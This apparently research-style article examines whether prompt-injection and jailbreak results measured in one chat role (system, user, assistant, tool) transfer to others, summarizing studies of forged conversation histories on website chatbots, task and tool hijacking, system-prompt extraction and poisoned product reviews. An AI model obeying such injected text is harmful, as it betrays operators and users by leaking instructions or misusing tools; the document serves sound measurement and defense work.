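# Does behavior elicited through one chat role transfer to the other roles?

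## Chat roles and the order of authority among them

A chat model is a language model trained to take a conversation as input and produce the next reply. The conversation usually has more than two authors. In a shopping assistant, for example, the company that built it writes standing instructions, a customer types questions, the model's earlier replies stay on record, and programs add search results, files and web pages. Chat software labels each piece of text with a role, and developers train models to prioritize instructions in some roles over those in others. Products depend on that ranking for their security, because anyone who can edit a web page can put instructions into it. A safety test that puts adversarial text in one role is informative about products that put outside text in another only if the model's behavior transfers between the roles, which their design does not guarantee.

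### From a list of messages to one stream of text

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application always sets the role, never the model. The model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so software first converts the list using a chat template. This is a fixed format that writes the messages one after another and adds special tokens to mark where each begins and ends and which role it has. OpenAI publishes such a template, called harmony, for its downloadable gpt-oss models and warns that they will not work correctly without it.

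Suppose a kettle shop runs an assistant with the system message "You help customers of a kettle shop." A customer asks whether the steel kettle is noisy, the model calls a program that looks up reviews, and the program returns "Boils fast, hums a little." In a simplified template, the model then receives all of these messages in order as one continuous text, so the shop's instruction and a stranger's review are part of the same input. Each message begins with an opening marker and the name of its role, and ends with a closing marker. The shop's sentence is labeled "system", the customer's question "user", the call to the review program "assistant", and the review "tool". The text ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes its reply by continuing from there. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the provider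 controls the markers, while an attacker controls the style of the text between them.

The conventional chat template has three roles, system, user and assistant, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*. Applications that let a model use other software also need a tool role. The system message contains standing instructions, and in most applications the builder writes it. OpenAI reserves the system role for its own messages and gives builders a developer role, so the developer message in the gpt-oss template contains what is elsewhere called the system prompt, according to *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of the company's guide.

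The user role contains what end users type, though OpenAI also describes it as "a catch-all for data" that someone wants to give the model. The assistant role is for the model's replies, but a developer can also send assistant messages that no model produced. Tool messages contain the output of programs, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

Chat templates sometimes have bugs. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, lists places where the template shipped with gpt-oss-120b departed from the published format, mostly around tool calls and the tool role. Two people who run the same model may therefore feed it slightly different streams.

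### A ranking for conflicting instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the ranking that most later work starts from. They argued that models often gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. To fix this, they gave system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and then tool outputs.

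The order matters only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranking ones. The model should follow aligned instructions, so a car-sales bot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to. A misaligned instruction contradicts the higher-ranking ones or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

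Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this behavior with two kinds of synthetic examples. For aligned instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking text were absent. For simplicity, they counted every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as misaligned. They report that defense against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and that robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% although the training included no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

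OpenAI has since loosened that rule. The Model Spec calls its ranking the chain of command. Root rules, which no message can override, rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines, which are weak defaults. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted text or images inside any other message rank below all of these and have no authority. The model is meant to first collect candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, giving each candidate the level of the message that contains it. It then discards any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

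Instructions in a tool result have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. It can do so implicitly, a point that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to October 2025. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, the assistant should normally follow the project's README file. So a model that obeys an instruction in a file has not necessarily failed, and an experimenter has to check what the user asked for before scoring the result.

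| Role | Wallace and colleagues | *OpenAI harmony 响应格式* | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Highest; the builder writes it | First | Below root rules; OpenAI writes it |
| Developer | No separate role | Second | Below system |
| User | Medium | Third | Below developer |
| Assistant | Lower | Fourth | None |
| Tool | Lowest | Fifth | None by default |

The three versions give the same order of authority down to the user and differ slightly below that. The harmony guide ranks the assistant's earlier messages above tool results, while the Model Spec gives neither any authority of its own.

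OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its chain of command as updated, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The new text does say more about context such as memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's counterpart, the Claude Constitution, emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action.

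*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels of authority, compared with three or four in earlier published training recipes, and treats violations at the top as more severe than violations at the bottom. Models may also learn some of the ranking without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that they learn from large collections of recorded conversations, in which the reply nearly always obeys the system prompt. These rankings describe what developers want, but OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

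A harmless instruction, "Please answer in French", shows how the model should treat each role in the kettle shop's conversation. In the system message, it is a standing rule, and the model should answer every customer in French. In the customer's message, it is a request, and the model should follow it because no higher-ranking message contradicts it. A shop rule requiring English would override the request. At the end of the review, it is only text that a reviewer wrote, so the model should answer in the customer's language, though it can still mention that the kettle hums. Tool text, as Ye and colleagues put it, should inform but not command. Authority, the right of a text to give instructions, is thus separate from credibility, which is how far the model believes the text.

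### Role, channel and position

The review reached the kettle shop's model as a tool result because the shop's programmers chose that arrangement. The review itself came from a website, and that route is its channel. A channel is the way text gets to the model, such as a person typing, a web page or a stored document, and the application decides which role each channel gets. (In OpenAI's harmony format, "channel" means something else, a label that separates a model's reasoning from its visible answer.)

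Another shop might look up reviews before the conversation starts and paste them into the system prompt, under a heading such as "What customers say". The same sentence from the same website then carries the label with the most authority. Developers train models to give text under a privileged label greater influence, which is why *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labeling as a security requirement. A third common arrangement puts the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. Wallace and colleagues suggest this to builders and warn against joining the two in one prompt. The separation keeps instructions apart from data, but it also gives third-party text the label that normally belongs to the customer.

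Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority even in a high-ranking message, which partly settles the case of the pasted review. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer message asks the model to classify a quoted blog comment. The comment is an advertisement with an added line telling language models that it is not spam, and the model should still classify it as spam. OpenAI advises builders to put such text in a special block for untrusted content or in a data format like JSON. If a builder pastes the review without marking it, the model should make its best guess at where the quoted text starts and stops, which OpenAI concedes can be extremely difficult. The intended authority of a sentence therefore depends on both its role and whether it is marked as quoted, so an experiment that reports only the role omits information needed to determine that authority.

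In ordinary conversations, a text's position in the token stream is tied to its role. The system message comes first, and a tool result often comes last, right before the model's reply. Moving a sentence from the system message into a tool result therefore usually moves it later in the stream as well, and either change could explain a difference in behavior. Under the chain of command, position matters only between instructions at the same level of authority, where a later one replaces an earlier one, so a tool result gains no authority by coming last.

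### Kinds of attack and how researchers count them

Two kinds of adversarial text exploit these arrangements. A jailbreak tries to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime. Wallace and colleagues observe that a jailbreak need not conflict with anything else in the conversation, because it targets the model's safety training. A prompt injection tries to make a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. It targets the application, and the damage depends on what the application can do. An injected email can do little harm if the program only summarizes mail, but a great deal if it can also forward mail.

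A prompt injection is direct if the user writes it and indirect if it arrives in outside content. These terms describe who wrote the injection and how it arrived, so they don't determine its chat role. Ye and colleagues match direct injection to the user role and indirect injection to the tool role, which fits the agents they tested. It would not fit a shop that pastes reviews into its system prompt, because an indirect injection in a review would then appear in the system role, which has the most authority in the conversation. An attack can also be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, as when a user disguises a message as a system prompt to get forbidden help.

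Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the adversarial text, but each experimenter decides what counts as success. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues used a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. In another, they hid commands in a web page and counted an attack as successful when the model uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Equal success rates in the two experiments would not mean that the user and tool roles were equally vulnerable, because the attacks required different behavior from the model to succeed.

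Benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy often use a compliance rate instead, which is the share of trials in which the model follows the higher-ranking instruction. A high rate is good here, although "compliance" could also be read as giving in to the attacker. The two rates need not add up to 100%. Suppose a system message requires English, a user demands French, and in 100 trials the model answers in English 60 times, answers in French 25 times and refuses to answer 15 times. The success rate of the user's demand is 25%, and the compliance rate is 60%, or 75% if refusals count as compliance.

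## What transfer between roles means and how to test for it

For a model m, an adversarial text t and a role r, let p(m, t, r) be the probability that m produces the behavior t is designed to elicit when t appears in role r. An attack success rate estimates the average of p over a set of texts. Behavior transfers from the user role to the tool role if some useful feature of p stays the same when only r changes, from "user" to "tool". Different safety claims depend on different features staying the same, so "transfer" can mean at least four things.

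### Four kinds of transfer

Level transfers if p is about equal in the two roles. If level transfers and attacks succeed 4% of the time in user messages, a company could expect them to succeed about 4% of the time in tool results.

Behavior transfers between two roles if the texts that elicit it in one role also elicit it in the other. Equal success rates don't guarantee this. Suppose a researcher tries the same ten attacks on a model in user messages and in tool results, and five succeed in each role. Both success rates are 50%, but the five that work in tool results could be the five that fail in user messages. A filter that recognizes only the attacks that work in user messages would then miss every attack that works in tool results.

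A ranking of models by robustness transfers if the order is the same in both roles. A defense transfers if it lowers the success rate in both roles. A defense that cuts the rate from 40% to 5% in user messages, but only from 40% to 35% in tool results, transfers only weakly.

Ranking can transfer perfectly while level fails, as in these invented success rates for three models:

| Model | Attacks in user messages | Same attacks in tool results |
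|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 70% |

Model A is the most robust in both roles and Model C the least, so a buyer who compared the models on user attacks alone would still choose the right one. But the buyer would badly overestimate its safety, because attacks on Model A succeed fifteen times as often in tool results as in user messages. The rank correlation between the two columns is still 1, since it depends only on the order of the models.

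McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) report a milder case in *IH-Benchmark*. They tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between system and user messages and between user messages and tool outputs. Compliance rates on the two sets correlated at 0.83, but averaged 84.6% on the first and 69.6% on the second. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first set and 61.2% on the second. The two sets also use different tasks and rules, so the gap can't be attributed to roles alone. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) has a design closer to the one needed to support a claim about ranking. It compares 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools, and applies the same scoring rules to attacks on two surfaces.

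### The argument for generalizing

Someone who tests a model in one role and draws a conclusion about another needs at least one of these premises:

1. The response depends on the model and the text, and little on the role.
2. Where the role matters, it follows the official hierarchy, so a test in a higher-ranking role gives the worst case for lower-ranking ones.
3. Models that are robust in one role are robust in others.
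4. A defense that works in one role works in the others.

Premise 1 would justify the most conclusions about transfer. If p is nearly the same in every role for each model and text, then level, text and ranking all transfer, and a test in any one role is enough. Defenses also transfer if the premise still holds for the defended model. A defense can make the premise false, since training a model to distrust tool results, for example, works by making its response depend on the role.

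Even harmless text gives some evidence against a strict version of this premise. *Position is Power* (2025) found that six commercial models gave measurably different outputs when the same demographic information was in the system prompt rather than the user prompt. Attacks can show larger differences. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found that injected prompts triggered unauthorized tasks in 25–100% of cases when website chatbots broke role boundaries, compared with 0–25% when they kept roles properly separated.

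Premise 2 allows p to vary by role but assumes it is highest in the system role, lower in the user role and lowest in the tool role. The rate measured in one role is therefore an upper bound for the roles below it. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time in user messages, it should succeed at most 3% of the time in tool results. But a 3% rate in tool results would not limit how high the rate in user messages could be. A high rate in user messages also doesn't imply a high rate in tool results, since an attack that succeeds 60% of the time in user messages could have any rate from 0% to 60% in tool results.

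The hierarchy may not give such a bound, for two reasons. First, it ranks roles by authority, but no role has the authority to request what a jailbreak asks for, so the ranking gives no reason to expect any particular role to be the worst case. Second, an attack can rely on credibility instead of authority, for instance by falsely stating that someone has already checked an answer. A model might believe that more readily in a tool result than in a user message. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected untrusted text to do less harm in a tool result but often found the opposite. Such a case is an inversion, where text in a lower-ranking role influences the model more than the same text in a higher-ranking one. A bound has to hold for every attack that matters, so one reliable inversion invalidates the bound for that model.

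Premise 3 can hold despite a few exceptions because it describes a tendency across models. If it is read as a claim about how models rank, it would justify using chat tests to choose a model for an email agent, but not concluding that the chosen model is safe enough, as Model A in the table shows. Similarly, Premise 4 would justify adding a defense that has worked elsewhere, but would not establish how much risk remains.

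If premise 1 holds, a rate measured in one role applies to the others. If it fails, premise 2 still gives an upper bound on the rate, but only for roles ranked below the tested one. If the hierarchy doesn't predict which role has the higher rate either, premises 3 and 4 can still support comparative advice, such as "use this model" or "turn this defense on", without estimating a rate. If all four fail, a result is evidence only about the role tested.

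### The matched test

A matched test sends the same text to the same model under different roles and holds everything else fixed. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal version. It describes a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. A researcher takes a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, called a probe, and compares g(s + x, d) with g(s, x + d). The model should carry out the probe in the first case, where it is part of the instructions, and only process it in the second, where it is part of the data.

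One of Zverev and colleagues' tasks is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis, so they can tell whether the model answered the probe by checking for that word, which they call a witness. Among probes whose witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, their separation score is the share whose witness does not appear when the probe is in the data. If the witness appears for 80 probes in the instructions, and for 60 of those same probes in the data, the score is 20/80, or 25%.

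A low separation score means that text transfers almost completely from instructions to data, which is bad for security. The score leaves out probes that work in the data but not in the instructions, so a researcher looking for such inversions has to count them separately.

Unwanted transfer can also look like success if only one role is tested. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built like Wallace and colleagues' instruction-hierarchy training data. They then gave it a system message that said when to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence telling it to disregard those limits. When the added sentence was in the user message, the model correctly refused 99.8% of the time. When it was in the system message, the model still refused 99.2% of the time, even though the system message has the authority to lift its own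 limits. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time with the sentence in the user message and 74% with it in the system message.

If Wang and colleagues had put the sentence only in user messages, the tuned model would have seemed to respect roles almost perfectly, when it may instead have learned to refuse whenever that kind of sentence appeared. Testing attacks in only one role can't distinguish these explanations, because the kind of text and the role always occur together. A good matched test includes texts whose correct response depends on the role.

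### Confounds in comparing roles

Changing a role label in a real application usually changes other things as well. For example, *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases in which identical malicious text appeared either in the user message or in text attached to a tool. In 74 cases, the tool text was a description of what the tool does, which the model reads before calling any tool. It was a tool's output in only 24, so the combined figure for tool text mostly reflects tool descriptions.

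In the simplest comparison, Qwen3 Next 80B followed the malicious text in 16.0% of user-message cases and 41.5% of tool cases, which makes tools look more dangerous by 25.5 percentage points. But the model had no tools to call in the user-message condition, and the two conditions were scored differently. When Syed and Yasaei made the same tools available in both conditions and applied the same check for a malicious tool call, the user-message rate rose to 83.7%, 42.2 points above the tool rate. For DeepSeek V3, the same correction turned a 10.5-point difference into a 30.3-point difference in the opposite direction. With tools available but no malicious text, the success rate was zero for all ten models, so the models weren't making those calls without the malicious text.

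Syed and Yasaei concede that one difference remains. A model reads a tool description while deciding which tool to call, but it treats a user message as its task.

Position is another confound because it usually changes along with the role. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow the system message and treat the user message as data. In one test, the model resisted an attack every time when its main instruction came first in the system message, but less than half the time after the researchers inserted harmless general sentences before that instruction. The model also became worse at following the system message when they inserted empty tokens or changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. None of these changes altered the role labels. Researchers can separate the effects of role and position by varying position within each role, for example by adding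 harmless text before the instruction.

Adversarial text may also be the whole message in one condition and follow a long email in another. *IH-Benchmark* varies the placement within tool outputs, where some injected instructions simply follow the real content and others come after formatting that imitates the end of the data. It does not vary placement in its user-message conflicts, which is one reason not to treat the benchmark as a matched test. A comparison of roles should use the same surrounding text in each role or report placement as a separate factor.

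An injected instruction in a tool result usually competes with something the user has asked for, whereas the same instruction in a user message may be the only request. A model could ignore the instruction in a tool result because the user has asked it to summarize an email, and would perhaps also ignore it in a user message that included the summary request. Syed and Yasaei control for this difference by keeping the user's underlying task identical in both conditions.

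Success also has to mean the same thing in each role. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities are comparable and the measurements of them are valid. They discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99^392).

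The number of tries can reverse a comparison between roles. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in a user message and 1% of the time in an email. If tries are independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails succeeds at least once about 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a single user message. The per-message rate is the right measure of the role's effect, but the rate over 50 emails matters more to the owner of the inbox.

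Scoring errors can create a difference in measured rates even with equal numbers of tries. If a judge correctly counts a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of missed successes and wrongly counted failures differs. The same could happen with two roles if, for example, a judge more often misses successes in long answers about retrieved documents. Syed and Yasaei's judge missed some successes in user messages, which is one reason they prefer the version of their comparison that checks tool calls automatically.

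A last difficulty is that attackers may have refined a set of texts over many attempts against user messages. If those texts fail in tool results, the tool role may be safer, or nobody may have tuned an attack for it. Gros and Gleave therefore ran a separate search for each prompt layout, with roughly equal effort. Because the texts then differ between layouts, these searches estimate how high p can go in each role when the attacker adapts. A claim about text transfer still needs a matched test, which estimates how p changes between roles for a given text, and a claim about the safety of a deployment needs both.

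### The same-role control

When two instructions conflict, a model may favor one of them for reasons unrelated to roles. It may tend to follow whichever comes first, or write plain prose more readily than a table. A same-role control measures such preferences by putting both conflicting instructions in one role.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that software can check automatically, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. The study first tested the instructions without a conflict, and all eight models followed them at least 94% of the time. It then put one instruction in the system message and the opposing one in the user message. In the control, both instructions were in the user role. The study also swapped the instructions in each pair, so that a general preference for prose, for example,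 would not be mistaken for a tendency to follow the system message.

The System Authority Delta is the rate at which a model follows the system instruction minus the rate at which it follows the first instruction in a control where both instructions are in the user role. The first rate alone doesn't show whether the system role makes an instruction stronger. Suppose a model follows the system message in 60% of conflicts. If the control rate is 80%, moving the first instruction to the system message lowered the rate at which the model follows it by 20 points. If the control rate is 30%, the move raised it by 30 points.

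Three of the eight models had clearly positive values, with Gemma-4-31B highest at +0.45. Three had negative values, with Llama-3.1-8B lowest at −0.29, and two had values close to zero. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, provides a check on the method. Its chat template has no separate system role and places system text in the user's turn, so the model receives nearly the same input in the conflict and the control. If the control is sound, its value should be near zero, and it was +0.02.

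The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the role label, because moving an instruction from the user message to the system message also puts a message boundary between the two instructions. A further condition with two consecutive user messages, where the template allows it, would separate these effects. To test tool attacks the same way, a researcher could put the user's task and the injected instruction together in the user role, then move only the injected instruction into a tool result.

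### What zero successes in ten trials can rule out

Suppose a researcher tries ten attacks in tool results and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

With zero successes in ten trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (one-sided 95% bound). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a study that a treatment is harmless. With α = 0.05 and n as the number of trials, the same formula shows that it takes 59 trials without a success to bring the bound below 5%,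 and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The usual error bar misses this uncertainty because its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero whenever the observed rate p̂ is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are often too narrow in small evaluations of language models, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For zero successes in ten trials, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 28%.

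Running one attack ten times provides evidence about that attack alone, unlike running ten different attacks once each. Running ten slight rewordings of the same attack is not much better. Bowyer and colleagues show that uncertainty intervals can be misleading when the calculation treats groups of related questions as independent.

Small samples make it equally hard to show that the level of a behavior fails to transfer. Suppose ten texts are each tried in both roles, with three successes in user messages and none in tool results. Only the three texts with different outcomes help show which role produces more successes. If the role had no effect, each of those texts would be as likely to succeed only in the tool result as only in the user message, so all three would succeed only in the user message one time in eight.

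The number of models tested limits how precisely a study can compare model rankings. Syed and Yasaei ranked ten models on two sets of tool attacks, their own and one from an existing benchmark, and found a rank correlation of 0.62. The 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to very strong, even though the attacks in both sets came through tools.

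## The same injected text under system, assistant, user and tool labels

Kaya and colleagues came close to a matched test of premise 1, the claim that a model's response depends little on the role. They tested eleven commercial models with four attacker goals. They chose their conditions after studying chatbots on real websites, many of which give strangers' text a role label it should never have.

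### Mislabeled text on real websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their site with a ready-made plugin that passes messages between a visitor's browser and a commercial model. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 such plugins, found on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 snapshot of the web. Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of those sites, accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new message without checking whether anyone has changed it, so a visitor can forge earlier messages. Seven of the eight accept both forged system messages and forged assistant messages, and the eighth accepts only forged assistant messages.

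Fifteen plugins can also scrape a site's pages to give the chatbot product information, and they collect customer reviews along with the shop's own text. Only one of the fifteen inserts the scraped text as a tool result. Seven use the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. Some of these labels could be wrong, because the researchers had no access to the request logs for most of the commercial plugins and worked out the label by asking the chatbot. To check whether reviews reach chatbots in practice, the researchers picked 100 online shops that use the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews, and 13 of the 36 chatbots could give details of a particular customer's complaint.

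The researchers also tried to make 300 live chatbots reveal their system prompts by sending them forged messages. A plain request in a user message worked on 1% of them. A forged instruction followed by a short request worked on 56% under the system label and 55% under the assistant label. The increase from 1% is weak evidence about roles, because the plain request lacked the adversarial text. The two forged conditions are a better comparison. Their overall rates were nearly equal, which seems to support premise 1, but many individual chatbots may have leaked under only one label. The researchers extracted prompts from 219 chatbots (73%) in total. If all these percentages refer to the same 300 chatbots, about 115 leaked under both labels, about 50 under the system label alone and about 50 under the assistant label alone, so about a third leaked under only one label. Chance may account for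 part of this, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently on a second try.

The maker of the most popular plugin moved the history to its own servers about two months after Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw. Another maker replied that some workflows rely on editing messages, and only added a warning to its logs. Edits to the history are not hard to detect. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested integrity checks on stored histories. The checks caught all 126 alterations with each model and raised no false alarms. Role boundaries also fail on much larger platforms. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) showed that third-party apps inside ChatGPT could write into the shared conversation with system priority. The attacks affected all six models tested.

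### Forged messages under three labels

For their controlled experiments, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated sales chatbot for a water bottle brand and ran it on five models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. The attacker tried to make the chatbot do one of three things: reveal its system prompt (prompt extraction), write a short program unrelated to selling bottles (task hijacking), or misuse a notification tool to send a link of the attacker's choice to a company-wide channel (tool hijacking).

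The chatbot had one of three system prompts. The weak one gave it a sales job without strict limits, the hardened one told it to refuse work outside that job, and the third also explicitly banned programming. The first two follow templates that the researchers found in 36% and 33% of the prompts they extracted from live sites. The researchers placed adversarial text, falsely stating that the chatbot's role or tool instructions had changed, in a system, assistant or user message. They ran each combination ten times and counted successes.

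With the weak prompt, task hijacking succeeded in an average of 9.8 of 10 runs under the system label, 5.9 under the assistant label and 1.0 under the user label. This is strong evidence against premise 1, although the averages cover different models. Only the five OpenAI models received system injections, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, at the top of the conversation. For those five models, the averages were 9.8 under system, 5.2 under assistant and 0 under user.

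Mixing the models does more damage in tool hijacking. The overall averages with the weak prompt are 3.0 for system, 4.8 for assistant and 3.7 for user, as if the system role were the safest. On the OpenAI models alone they are 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The apparent inversion comes from the Google models and some of the Anthropic models, which often failed this test but count only toward the assistant and user averages. Separating the providers avoids the problem. These are the average successes out of ten:

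| Goal and system prompt | OpenAI, system | OpenAI, assistant | OpenAI, user | Anthropic, assistant | Anthropic, user | Google, assistant | Google, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction, weak | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Prompt extraction, hardened | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Prompt extraction, programming ban | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Task hijacking, weak | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
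| Task hijacking, hardened | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Task hijacking, programming ban | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Tool hijacking, weak | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Tool hijacking, hardened | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Tool hijacking, programming ban | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Across all goals and prompts, attacks on the OpenAI models succeeded 54% of the time under the system label, 27% under the assistant label and 2% under the user label. But the gap depends heavily on the goal and the model. In tool hijacking, attacks on the three Gemini models succeeded in 89 of 90 runs under the assistant label and in all 90 under the user label. Premise 1 holds for those models and that goal, because the attack nearly always works in both roles.

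Claude Sonnet 4 is at the other extreme. None of the 90 user-message attacks across all goals succeeded, but tool hijacking under the assistant label succeeded in all 30 runs. Testing this model only with user messages would not have revealed the weakness, and running more of those trials would probably not have helped.

A few results run in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1-mini with the weak prompt revealed it in 0 of 10 runs under the system label, 4 under assistant and 6 under user. Gemini 2.0 Flash revealed it once under assistant and 9 times under user. Across eleven models, three goals and three prompts, the attack succeeded more often under the assistant label than the user label in 42 of 99 comparisons, and less often in 5. The other 52 are ties, nearly always because the attack failed or succeeded in every run under both labels.

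Each cell has only ten runs, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and a difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance. The Gemini 2.0 Flash result is harder to attribute to chance, because if the label made no difference, ten successes would split as unevenly as 9 to 1 only about one time in a thousand.

Kaya and colleagues treat both system and assistant as privileged roles, and read the low rates under the user label as evidence that the models' built-in safeguards work. But OpenAI ranks assistant messages below user messages, and forged assistant messages were far more effective than user messages on its models. Given this inversion, premise 2 also has a problem, because the success rate in user messages would not have been an upper bound for forged assistant messages.

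Message layout could explain part of the gap between the assistant and user labels. Under the system and assistant labels, the adversarial instructions were in their own message, followed by a short user request. Under the user label, the instructions and the request were in one message, so moving the attack to the user role also removed a message boundary.

Comparing system with assistant avoids this flaw because both use the same layout. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the label itself has an effect, at least on average. The effect is less consistent in individual cells. With the hardened prompt, tool hijacking on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 0 of 10 runs under system and 10 of 10 under assistant. When the prompt also banned programming, a rule unrelated to notifications, hijacking succeeded in all ten runs under both labels. A small change elsewhere in the conversation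 can therefore make a role that looked completely safe look completely unsafe.

For each goal, the researchers wrote five variants of the adversarial text and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. If those trials mostly used one role, the chosen text may favor that role. They therefore ran smaller tests with two other kinds of text, blunt commands and commands that first tell the model to disregard its instructions. Exploiting the plugins' flaws still raised success rates up to about threefold, so the finding does not depend on one style of attack.

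### One poisoned passage inserted in five ways

In the second experiment, the attacker is not the user but someone who posts a comment on a product page. The comment praises the product and then tells the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand. When a customer asks about the product, the software retrieves the passage with the comment and gives it to the model. Kaya and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model ran that search and put links from the results into its answer. The search tool was a realistic choice because 43 of 144 live chatbots with active tools had it.

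The researchers inserted the passage in five ways that they had seen in plugins or that providers recommend. They appended it to the system prompt or put it after the customer's question as a separate system, assistant, user or tool message. The OpenAI models received all five, and the other models all except the separate system message.

With the weak system prompt, the passage worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 9 of 10 runs when it was at the end of the system prompt. It worked once as a tool result and never as an assistant or user message. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it worked in 10 of 10 runs at the end of the system prompt, 10 as a user message, 4 as a tool result and 0 as an assistant message. Testing only the system prompt would therefore make the two models appear about equally vulnerable, while testing only user messages would make Claude appear safe and Gemini highly vulnerable.

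The researchers also varied the system prompt, as before, and ran every condition with and without tags that mark the passage as retrieved content. Pooling these six combinations gives 300 runs per insertion method for OpenAI's models and 180 for each of the other providers:

| Provider | End of system prompt | Separate system message | Assistant message | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
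| OpenAI | 22% | 17% | 11% | 27% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 27% | not possible | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Google | 59% | not possible | 41% | 69% | 23% |

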